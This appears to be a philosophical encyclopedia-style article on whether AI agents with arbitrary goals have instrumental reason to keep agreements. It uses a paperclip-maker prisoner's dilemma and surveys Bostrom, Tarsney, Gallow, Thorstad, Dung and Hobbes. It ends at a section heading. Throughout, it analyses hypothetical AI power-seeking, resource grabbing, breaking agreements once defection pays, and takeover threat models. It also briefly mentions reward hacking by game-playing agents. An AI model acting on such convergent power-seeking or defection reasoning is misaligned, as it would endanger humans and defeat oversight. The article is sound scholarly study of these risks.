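# Whether agents with arbitrary final goals have instrumental reason to accept cooperative constraints

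## The question and the ideas it rests on

In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about a goal. Agents that live alongside one another usually limit how they pursue their goals. For example, they keep promises that have become inconvenient and leave alone what belongs to others. They may do so because they care about each other, or because they think it right. Philosophers have long asked whether an agent with neither motive would still have reason to accept such limits, purely because doing so helps it achieve its goal. The question now also applies to AI, because an artificial agent could have a goal unconnected to the welfare of humans or any other agent.

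### Two makers and a stock of wire

In a simple example, one artificial agent aims only to make as many paperclips as possible, and another aims only to make as many staples as possible. Each holds three tons of steel wire, and they have agreed to leave each other's wire alone. Cooperating means keeping this agreement, and defecting means raiding the other's store. If both cooperate, each keeps its three tons. If only one defects, it ends up with five tons and the other with none, because the raid wastes a ton. If both defect, the fighting ruins four of the six tons and leaves them one each. They choose at the same time and will never deal with each other again.

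With one ton of wire as one unit of payoff, and the paperclip maker's payoff first in each cell, the possible outcomes are these:

| | Staple maker cooperates | Staple maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maker cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Paperclip maker defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the staple maker keeps the agreement, the paperclip maker gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by raiding. If the staple maker raids, the paperclip maker gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 1 by raiding. Raiding is better in both cases, so the paperclip maker doesn't need to guess what the staple maker will do. The staple maker faces the same numbers and reaches the same conclusion. Both raid and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the agreement.

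This is the prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs: the temptation to exploit a cooperator (here 5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the payoff for being exploited while cooperating (0). These numbers are a common choice, and New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses them for a version with playing cards. Only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round, but their size also matters when the two meet repeatedly. Because the reward of 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0,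 the two makers could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

Each maker needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should raid, and nobody has to compare the worth of a paperclip with the worth of a staple. Both can end up raiding even if only one is tempted to exploit a cooperator. Suppose the paperclip maker's payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 2, so that it would rather keep an agreement that the staple maker keeps. If it knows the staple maker's payoffs and knows that the staple maker reasons well, it can work out that the staple maker will raid, and its best reply is still to raid. Each again gets 1, although the paperclip maker had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator.

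Readers often resist the conclusion that both players should defect, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, blamed the usual story. People who imagine themselves as one of the prisoners tend to feel some sympathy for the other, so their ranking of the outcomes differs from the table's. The payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including sympathy. Yudkowsky therefore replaced the prisoners with humanity and a paperclip maximizer, which both want a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or become paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips. If humanity defects while the machine cooperates, three billion people are saved and the machine gets no paperclips. Hardly anyone would give up a billion lives for two paperclips, so defection looks like the decent choice. Yet if both sides defect, only one billion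 people are saved. Humanity's concern for the sick does not remove the dilemma, because neither side values what the other wants.

### Goals, reasons and constraints

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung contrasts this with money, which people want for what it buys. Similarly, an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips wants wire as a means of making them.

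An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it helps achieve one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of someone who wants to stay dry and so has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. The person would not have this reason if the umbrella were full of holes or if they wanted to get wet.

An agent can have an instrumental reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. The paperclip maker always has some reason to take more wire, because wire makes paperclips, but whether it ought to depends on what else taking the wire would bring about. Philosophers also disagree about where reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) contrasts desire-based theories, on which an agent's reasons depend on what it most wants, with value-based theories,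 on which they depend on what is worth wanting. Its example is a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He ought to press the button on a desire-based theory, but presumably not on a value-based one. Anyone who asks about agents with arbitrary goals has to take the goals as given and consider only the means, as a desire-based theory does. Some philosophers also hold that practical rationality consists entirely of reasoning about means. If they are right, an agent whose ends are better served by breaking a promise makes no mistake in breaking it, and morality has no rational authority over that agent.

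A cooperative constraint is a standing limit on how an agent pursues its goal, such as keeping agreements or not taking what others hold, which the agent observes even when a breach would serve its goal better at that moment. The question is hard because an agent has instrumental reason to do whatever serves its goal, and the constraint matters only when breaking it would do that better. The act of keeping an agreement, considered alone, therefore cannot supply the reason. Any reason has to come from the effects of being an agent that has the constraint, for instance that other agents will deal with it. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea.

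People who ask whether a machine would cooperate can mean several things. One is whether it would cooperate when doing so serves its goal. Suppose a court fined every raider 3 units. Raiding a cooperator would then bring 2 instead of 5, and raiding a raider would bring −2 instead of 1, so keeping the agreement would be better whichever move the other agent made. A paperclip maker that keeps the agreement under this fine has accepted no constraint, because it would raid without the fine.

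Being bound to cooperate is different from having an incentive to cooperate. A bound paperclip maker still cares only about paperclips, but it leaves the wire alone even though no court exists and taking the wire would give it a payoff of 5. It may have had an excellent reason to bind itself beforehand, but when it could take the wire, it keeps to the limit even if the payoffs favor breaking it.

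An agent might also care about the other party for its own sake, which changes the payoffs. Suppose the paperclip maker values each unit of staples at a fraction *w* of a unit of paperclips. If the staple maker cooperates, keeping the agreement is now worth 3 + 3*w* and raiding is worth 5, so the paperclip maker prefers to keep it when *w* is above two-thirds. If the staple maker raids, keeping the agreement is worth 5*w* and raiding back is worth 1 + *w*, so the paperclip maker prefers to keep it when *w* is above one quarter. With *w* above two-thirds, cooperation is therefore the better reply to either move, and no dilemma remains. But this result comes from giving the agent a different final goal, so we can't infer from it what the original paperclip maker has reason to do.

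In all of these cases, an onlooker would see only that the wire stays where it is. People who study AI systems face the same difficulty. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes inherent concern for others from valuing them only as a means to other goals. It observes that commentary on recent incidents has often failed to make this distinction, and that the public evidence would make it hard to draw.

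### Bostrom's two theses and his warning

How much the answer matters depends on which goals artificial agents could have and what they would do to pursue them. Much of the later discussion starts from two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out together in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which can serve any end. He allows for a few exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose. Bostrom does think,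 though, that a goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than humanlike values.

The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and come to want it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could know every moral truth and remain unmoved. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them. He also allows for a richer sense of "rational", used by some philosophers, in which a bizarre goal counts as irrational. An agent could be irrational in that sense and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. According to Dung, opponents have to maintain that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. If they are right, fewer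 kinds of agent would need a merely instrumental reason to cooperate.

Orthogonality by itself would leave the conduct of an unfamiliar agent almost impossible to foresee. The thesis of instrumental convergence supplies some predictability. It holds that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* disputes the step from what would help a goal to what agents will in fact do.) Bostrom discusses five such means:

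- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, which is keeping one's final goals unchanged, because a paperclip maker that came to prefer staples would stop making paperclips;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
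- resource acquisition, because matter and energy are useful for nearly any project.

An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to acquire more resources. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it could use those resources to keep checking that it has made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

Keeping agreements is not on the list, and the goal of acquiring resources gives an agent a reason to break them whenever somebody else holds the resources. But Bostrom draws his broadest conclusions about acquisition for what he calls a singleton, an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide the world's affairs alone. He writes that if an agent may have powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the question in ways nobody yet fully understands. This applies to the paperclip maker, which has a staple maker across the yard.

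In his conclusion, he grants that it might be possible to arrange matters so that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi does best by promoting human welfare. But he warns that once the agent expects to get more decimals by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn." The agent need not be malicious or change its goal for this to happen. An agent that keeps the agreement about the wire only because doing so serves its goal will break it as soon as it expects a raid to serve that goal better, and a long record of good conduct is no evidence that this will never happen.

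This plainly applies to cooperation that depends on current payoffs. It is less clear that it applies to an agent that has bound itself, and Bostrom's paper gives a reason for doubt. Among the exceptions to goal-content integrity, he mentions an agent that misses out on good deals because potential partners cannot trust it. Such an agent might adopt honoring its commitments as an additional final goal and let others verify that it had done so. It would then count breaking a commitment as a loss in itself, to be weighed against the extra wire. It would have adopted the new goal for purely instrumental reasons, without coming to care about staples. Bostrom does not work out when an agent would benefit from this, or whether one strong enough to take what it wanted would do so.

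In an older, more hopeful tradition, reasoning about means leads toward cooperation whatever one's ends are. Sharadin traces it through several philosophers. On a common reading of Immanuel Kant, agents with limited strength and knowledge will sometimes need help, whatever they are trying to do, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls argued that people with quite different ideas of a good life would all want certain basic goods and would agree on principles of justice to secure them. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, applies this idea to machines. He argues that an artificial system that can foresee benefits and harms, make commitments and regulate its own behavior could negotiate terms that bind both sides, without needing human feelings. He thinks even superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are worth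 more as partners than as "peons or fodder," though he admits that this is speculation. The case for cooperation is strongest where agents need each other, as they do on this reading of Kant, but a machine might be capable enough to manage alone.

### The tests

Before concluding that the paperclip maker has instrumental reason to accept a cooperative constraint, we should consider the simplest explanations of its good behavior. If ordinary incentives already keep it out of the staple maker's store, a constraint is not needed to explain why it stays out.

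1. Which final goals does the claim cover, and what would refute it? A claim about most goals is much easier to defend than a claim about all of them.
2. Do repeated dealings, or penalties from outside, already make it pay to keep the agreement?
3. Where they do not, does an agent still gain from a disposition to keep agreements, after subtracting what it loses on the occasions when a breach would have paid?
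4. How much can the staple maker verify about the paperclip maker's program and goals? A disposition that nobody can detect attracts no partners.
5. If one maker is much stronger than the other, does it get more from an agreement than from simply taking the wire?
6. Will an agreement between equals last once one of them has become stronger?
7. Does the paperclip maker have reason to keep the goal it has now?
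8. If its goal may change, what happens to the agreements it made in the service of the old one?
9. Do AI agents in experiments behave as the theory would lead one to expect?

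## State which goals the claim covers and what it would refute

An agent whose only final goal is to break agreements has no reason to keep them, except perhaps to win enough trust to break bigger ones. So it is false that every possible agent has instrumental reason to accept a cooperative constraint, and nobody needs to defend that claim. Bostrom's thesis about resources and self-preservation covers a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so, as Sharadin points out, one strange goal that doesn't fit cannot refute it. The same standard should apply to a claim about cooperation. But unless "a wide range" has a definite meaning, nothing could count against the claim.

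Armstrong's list of convergent means in *General Purpose Intelligence* includes the ability to cooperate with others of similar ability, along with skill at negotiating, threatening and cajoling. He writes that almost any agent would benefit from these, but adds in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. An agent can have this ability without giving anything up, whereas accepting a cooperative constraint means giving up whatever it could have gained from a breach, so the case for accepting one is harder to make.

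Several philosophers have tried to define "almost any goal" so that they can judge whether AI agents would seek power. Their methods also work for judging whether agents would keep agreements, and an objection to one claim often applies to the other.

### Goals drawn at random

One way to represent ignorance of an agent's goals is to treat them as randomly drawn. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a numerical utility and follows the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney calls an agent random if its utilities are drawn from a probability distribution that favors no outcome in advance, rules out no assignment of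 utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

Suppose that such an agent has to choose between two positions, and that one ranks above the other in some respect, such as power. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- weak, if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other;
- strict, if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position;
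- absolute, if it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The result has to hold for every distribution with the three properties, so nobody can obtain it by picking a convenient one.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the various outcomes. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, but it may not, because the extra possibilities may be of no use to it. The agent is certain to choose the position only if the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, because then an agent with any preference at all can do a little better there. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money or energy come close to having this effect.

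A promise by itself has the opposite effect. If the paperclip maker binds itself never to raid and nobody treats it differently, it can bring about fewer outcomes than before, and an agent with a random goal is more likely to stay free. Any convergent reason to bind oneself must therefore come from how others respond. Suppose the staple maker will deal only with a partner that has bound itself. The paperclip maker then loses some possibilities by binding itself and gains others, so neither choice offers everything the other does.

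For cases like this, Tarsney uses a looser comparison that ignores which particular outcomes a position offers. He swaps the labels on the outcomes, and if one position's range then contains the other's, he counts the first position as more powerful. In general, this guarantees only weak convergence. It guarantees strict convergence if the relabeled range fits inside the larger one without touching its boundary.

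Suppose that the paperclip maker can bring about either of two outcomes alone, or any of three different outcomes as a trusted partner. If nothing distinguishes the five in advance, and we ignore ties, a random agent has a three in five chance of favoring one of the partner's outcomes, in which case it will accept the constraint. If it could bring about three outcomes alone and only two as a partner, it would probably refuse. The reason to keep agreements therefore depends on whether trust makes more outcomes available than the constraint rules out, which can't be determined by drawing goals at random.

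Often the options cannot be ranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, predicts what random agents will choose. For four possible outcomes, his proof compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise an outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent fully satisfied by every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent satisfied by only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option a random agent is more likely to take depends on how common each type of agent is, which the three properties don't determine.

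A treaty often resembles the first option because it protects each side against the worst the other could do, while a raid is more like the second because it improves the chance of the best result. So an agent that only wants to avoid losing all its wire has more reason to sign a treaty than one that is content only with five tons. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals doesn't know which kind of agent it is.

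Tarsney thinks that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility. He expects convergence to be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for absolute power and trying to get it is risky. But an agent close to absolute power gains almost nothing from a partner, so the convergent case for accepting constraints is weakest for the agents whose pursuit of power is easiest to predict.

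### Even odds

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses a different probability distribution over goals and reaches a more extreme result. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a score to every possible world, meaning every complete way things could turn out. Every world has the same expected score, scores above it are as likely as scores equally far below it, and knowing one world's score gives no information about another's. On these assumptions, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For every set of desires that favors raiding the staple maker, an equally probable set with the preferences reversed favors leaving the wire alone. In a single choice, Sia is therefore as likely to prefer keeping an agreement as breaking it.

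With more than two acts available, some may be likelier choices than others. But if the description of each world includes what Sia herself does, every act has a minimum probability of being chosen. This minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four, and it halves with each further act, so it guarantees very little when there are many. Seizing the world's resources may be one such act, and honoring every treaty may be another. A reader who is reassured by even odds on whether Sia seeks power must also accept even odds on whether she keeps her promises.

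The assumption that scores are independent makes Sia a very odd agent, who might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate the same world with 1,001. An agent with recognizable goals scores similar worlds similarly, so the even odds describe an observer's ignorance better than they describe any agent that someone is likely to build.

The odds also shift when an act leads to further choices. Gallow finds that random desires tend to favor acts that leave Sia more choices later, acts that leave less to chance (if the scores follow a normal distribution), and, in many simple cases, keeping her present desires. The first two tendencies might favor cooperation, since a partner can open up new projects and a treaty makes the partner's behavior easier to predict. But the second might also favor destroying the partner, if that made the future more predictable. Gallow is similarly cautious about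 human extinction, since a plan to bring it about might depend on an unpredictable human response.

He also warns against confusing more choices with safety. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she can commit to a whole plan in advance, she will probably play, because far more of the possible plans begin that way. A final settlement over the wire resembles the safe option because it leaves less to decide than a feud that goes on for years, so a bias towards having more choices does not make an agent favour the settlement.

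A reader of Gallow's draft objected that comparing one plan with another misses what convergence is about. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another with the same number of steps begins by improving technology and then makes larger changes. Random desires may favor each plan equally often, yet for almost all desires the best of *all* the available plans may begin by improving technology. Gallow had replied to an earlier version of the objection that such plans may also leave more to chance, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger. The objection is a good one. It means a defender of cooperation has to show that the best plans for most goals begin with becoming an agent that others can trust, and the even odds between one treaty and one raid matter less.

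### What keeping an agreement is compared with

Neither of these random draws settles what it means for an act to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the whole debate depends on this. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin describes a job applicant who is sure to get the job if he writes to the head of the department or the dean, and sure to lose it if he writes to the president of the college. If he didn't write to the head of the department, he would write to the dean. Writing to the head of the department therefore guarantees him the job without making it more likely than it would otherwise have been.

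Sharadin concludes that promotion, understood in terms of probability, is a comparison between two acts. Doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal if the first makes the goal more likely than the second does. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he has no other options. Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents may seldom face that choice. For many goals, acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts doesn't help. Someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as surely with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to stay middle-class is less likely to do so with the million.

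We also have to specify the alternative to keeping an agreement. Keeping agreements promotes almost any goal better than fighting everyone forever, but this is as uninformative as Brett's preference for people over poison. A constraint matters only where the agent could gain by breaking it. Suppose the paperclip maker needs a certain amount of wire and has no use for more. In the table below, the middle column compares keeping the agreement with raiding in a single meeting, when the staple maker might do either. The right-hand column compares being known to keep agreements with being known to raid, assuming the staple maker keeps its word only to those who keep theirs.

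| Wire needed | Keeping rather than raiding, once | Being a known keeper rather than a known raider |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 ton | Success less likely | No difference |
| More than 1 ton, up to 3 | No difference | Success instead of failure |
| More than 3 tons, up to 5 | Success less likely | No difference |

In a single meeting, then, the paperclip maker has no reason to keep the agreement rather than raid, however much wire its goal requires. Being known to keep agreements helps only if the goal requires more than the one ton that mutual raiding would leave, but no more than the three that mutual cooperation secures. The usual paperclip maker has no such limit and always prefers three tons to one. Sharadin also discusses a second account of promotion, which suits an agent that always wants more. On this account, roughly, an act promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to it.

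Modest goals weaken both claims about convergence. An agent that wants only a stick of gum has no reason to take over the world and little reason to cultivate partners. Sharadin suggests that if every agent, human or artificial, had a guaranteed basic income, agents would rarely have to choose between extreme resources and none. Agents whose goals the income covered would also have much less need to trade, and so much less instrumental reason to be trustworthy.

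### Helping a goal and pursuing it

Even if keeping agreements would help achieve almost any goal, it doesn't follow that almost any agent would keep them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad separates three claims about goals said to be instrumentally convergent. Goal Realization is the claim that achieving them would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of other goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the third claim supports the fear of a takeover. Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

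Gallow makes a related point that applies even to an agent with one goal. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Becoming trustworthy has drawbacks too. The paperclip maker might have to open its stores to inspection, or build a record over years, before anyone relied on it.

A defender of cooperation needs counterparts to all three of Thorstad's claims. Being a reliable partner would have to help a wide range of goals, a wide range of agents would have to become reliable partners, and they would have to remain reliable even when a breach could give them permanent control. The hope that instrumental reasoning will keep humans safe depends on the third claim, which is as demanding as the claim about power that alarms people. An agent with several goals might fail to remain reliable because it hated its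 partner or had promised more to somebody else.

The bank example does not weaken both sides equally, though, because a concern for fairness gives people a reason both to limit their pursuit of power and to keep their promises. But fairness is a final goal for someone who values it for its own sake, and the paperclip maker has no such goal to weigh against the extra wire.

### Goals that fall outside the claim

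Some goals give an agent no interest in a partner's cooperation. Suppose the paperclip maker wanted only for the staple maker to have as little wire as possible. Mutual cooperation would leave the staple maker with three tons and mutual raiding would leave it with one, so the paperclip maker would prefer mutual raiding. No agreement between the two could make both better off than that. But the paperclip maker could still keep agreements with other agents, and might be a dependable ally to the staple maker's enemies.

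An agent that cares only about the next minute has no reason to value a partner's goodwill tomorrow or fear a partner's revenge then. It might still complete an exchange that both sides carry out within the minute, but it has no reason to refrain from a raid that takes thirty seconds. Haste can have a similar effect in more ordinary agents. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and he notes that stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery. Stopping to build a reputation would also delay it.

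The claim also excludes goals that an agent can fully achieve alone and the goal of breaking agreements for its own sake. Tarsney raises the more general difficulty that an agent might strongly dislike some kind of act, whatever its results. If such dislikes are possible, no means is absolutely convergent, because some agents will refuse to take it. He adds that someone who doesn't know an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so the weaker forms of convergence may survive. The same reasoning applies to an intrinsic love or hatred of keeping promises.

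A defensible claim would cover final goals that reach beyond the present, require more than the agent can get alone, and do not consist in a partner's loss or in breaking the agreement. The claim is that for most such goals, in a wide range of situations where others can respond to what kind of agent they are dealing with, an agent achieves more if it is bound to keep its agreements than if it is free to break them. To refute this, a critic would have to show that for most of those goals a free agent does at least as well in those situations. Finding another eccentric goal that is an exception would not be enough. Nor can a defender support the claim with cases in which every single act of keeping the agreement serves the agent's goal, because the agent needs no constraint in those cases.

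### Arguments from having any goal at all

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid such exceptions by finding an attitude to others that serves every end. Kant's argument about mutual aid gives any agent that may need help a reason to want others to be helpful. The paperclip maker can accept this and still raid, because it would most like the staple maker to keep agreements while it breaks them itself, which is worth 5 to it, compared with 3 if both keep them. Kant would reply that the paperclip maker could not will everyone to act as it does, but an agent that reasons only about means does not need to will anything for everyone.

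In Sharadin's summary, Christine Korsgaard argues that every rational agent, whatever its goals, has an instrumental reason to value its own capacity for having goals. She uses this to argue that a commitment to morality is part of being an agent. The paperclip maker can accept the first claim, since it would make no paperclips without that capacity. But this reason doesn't extend to the staple maker's capacity, which produces no paperclips and competes for the wire. Korsgaard needs the capacity to be valuable in itself, wherever it occurs, rather than because it is useful to the agent that has it.

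Allan Gibbard replied by imagining an ideally coherent Caligula, modeled on the cruel Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This man could be free of mistakes of fact or logic. He could value his own capacity to set goals, because he needs it to plan his cruelties, and recognize the same capacity in his victims without being inclined to respect it. If this Caligula is possible, coherence alone does not commit an agent to caring about others. Korsgaard would have to find an inconsistency in him, and it is hard to see where it would be. But Gibbard's example doesn't settle whether such an agent has instrumental reason to cooperate. Caligula needs guards and suppliers, so he may have an excellent reason to pay them what he promised.

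Mark Schroeder comes closest to the question about arbitrary goals, because he holds that all practical reasons are instrumental. People usually take moral reasons to be reasons for everyone, so he has to explain how agents who want different things could share any. He answers that some acts could promote an agent's goals whatever those goals were. Sharadin illustrates this with a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it, which gives every agent a reason to press it. Keeping agreements promotes agents' goals less reliably, as the spiteful agent shows, and even a reason that everyone has may be too weak to decide what anyone does. Sharadin thinks that convergent reasons to seize resources, if they exist, are probably very weak, and Schroeder's argument doesn't ensure that reasons to cooperate are stronger. The paperclip maker could have some reason to keep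 its word and a much stronger reason to take two extra tons.

### What a positive answer would refute

The orthogonality thesis could still be true even if most agents had instrumental reason to accept cooperative constraints. A constraint limits the means an agent uses without changing its final goal. A highly intelligent paperclip maker that honored every agreement could still have making paperclips as its only final goal. It could also keep acquiring resources such as wire, provided it bought them rather than stole them.

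If agents with arbitrary final goals have instrumental reason to accept cooperative constraints, that would threaten the inference from Bostrom's two theses to the conclusion that AI is dangerous. Thorstad sets out Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument in six steps: (1) powerful AI agents become feasible; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with suitable goals are much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to use; (4) some agents with unsuitable goals seek power *over humans*; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) the result is a catastrophe. Instrumental reasons to cooperate bear directly only on step 4. Someone could accept that AI agents have such reasons and still believe that giving an AI the right goals is extremely difficult.

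Even that claim needs an assumption about conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. In his sense, each friend has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. When agents want different things and will not defer, an agent's power depends at least partly on whether it can stop the others and whether they can stop it. The two makers are in that position, and an agreement about the wire would limit what each could gain by weakening the other.

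Others attack an earlier step in the argument for danger. If they succeed, less depends on instrumental reasons. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but hold that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first, the human kind taken much further, and skill at finding means to a given goal in the second. If the word means general intelligence in both, the second premise becomes doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and if it means instrumental skill in both, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program, for example, has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back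 from the game and recognize that more electricity, or the death of its opponents, would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why an agent able to step back that far could not also ask whether winning was worth it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with two lists of thoughts for a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear such a system suppose it can think that it will lose if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also suppose it cannot think that some goals are better than others, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon find the line between the lists arbitrary. But a related thought, that one wins more often if others can rely on one's promises, is about means, so the program could have it without questioning its goal. If agents with arbitrary final goals do have instrumental reason to accept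 cooperative constraints, then even a narrowly instrumental intelligence could arrive at a form of promise-keeping.

Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, a highly intelligent system could not easily lose the first ability without damaging the second. According to Dung, Railton draws partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton's conclusion is about what is likely, and he does not say that a superintelligence must be moral.

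Dung answers both arguments by distinguishing understanding from motivation. A superintelligence might answer questions about what one ought to do better than any human, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring what it ought to do. It might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, since changing it would normally mean fewer paperclips. Dung has two replies to the objection that humans do revise their goals. One is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. People on hunger strike make this less obvious than he suggests, although they might be overriding the drive without giving it up. The other reply is that AI systems and humans may differ in this respect.

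Dung applies the same distinction to an argument from Olle Häggström. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and sincerely judging that one ought to do something always brings a motive to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise, moral realism, and about 41% towards the link between judgment and motive. But Dung reads that link as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. On this reading, the link does not prevent a machine from declaring that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the declaration was not a sincere moral judgment.

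The distinction also limits what we can learn from talking to AI systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model, to suppose it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human a tumor to speed up research, it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a reason to doubt that far more capable systems would carry out instructions so crudely. The reply shows some moral understanding, but on Dung's account a system can have that understanding without any moral motive.

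Dung's reply works against anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees good goals, because the orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Armstrong shows that opponents of the thesis must hold that, for some goal, even a society with a million years and vast resources could not design an efficient agent with that goal. Railton's claim about what is likely is harder to dismiss, and in response Dung considers how engineers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify, and it can become very good at this even when the reward makes little sense. For example, some game-playing systems have moved in circles indefinitely to collect points. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

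Dung infers from the possibility of bad final goals that a superintelligence might have instrumental reasons to annihilate humanity. Someone who believes in instrumental reasons for cooperation can accept that such goals are possible and still dispute the inference. They would have to show that a superintelligence with those goals stands to lose more by attacking than it could gain, or that it would have done better to commit itself to not attacking before it had the chance to attack.

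## Check whether repetition and enforcement already make cooperation pay

An agent that breaks an agreement may lose more than it gains, because others respond to the breach. Thomas Hobbes uses this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks), to answer a character he calls the Foole, who denies that justice exists. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that others may call it unjust to break them. But he asks why reason should forbid him to break one when he would benefit, especially if the gain would put him beyond the power of other men.

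Hobbes thinks promises do not bind when neither side has yet done its part and no power can compel them to. The two makers choose at the same time and have no court, so on his view they have no covenant to break. The Foole's question arises when the other side has already performed, or when some power could make it perform. Suppose the staple maker has left the paperclip maker's wire alone and can no longer change its move. The paperclip maker now gets 3 if it does the same and 5 if it raids.

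Hobbes's first answer is that nobody can survive a state of war by their own strength, so everyone needs confederates. A group would admit or keep a known covenant-breaker only by mistake. Relying on other people's mistakes for one's safety is unreasonable, so breaking a covenant is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well. His second answer is a sovereign who punishes breaches with a penalty greater than the benefit. He thinks there is no property or injustice without such a power.

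Hobbes argues from people's interest in staying alive. The paperclip maker also has this interest, because surviving helps it make paperclips. Whether Hobbes's answers succeed depends on how much the agent cares about the future and how likely others are to catch it defecting.

### How much the future has to count

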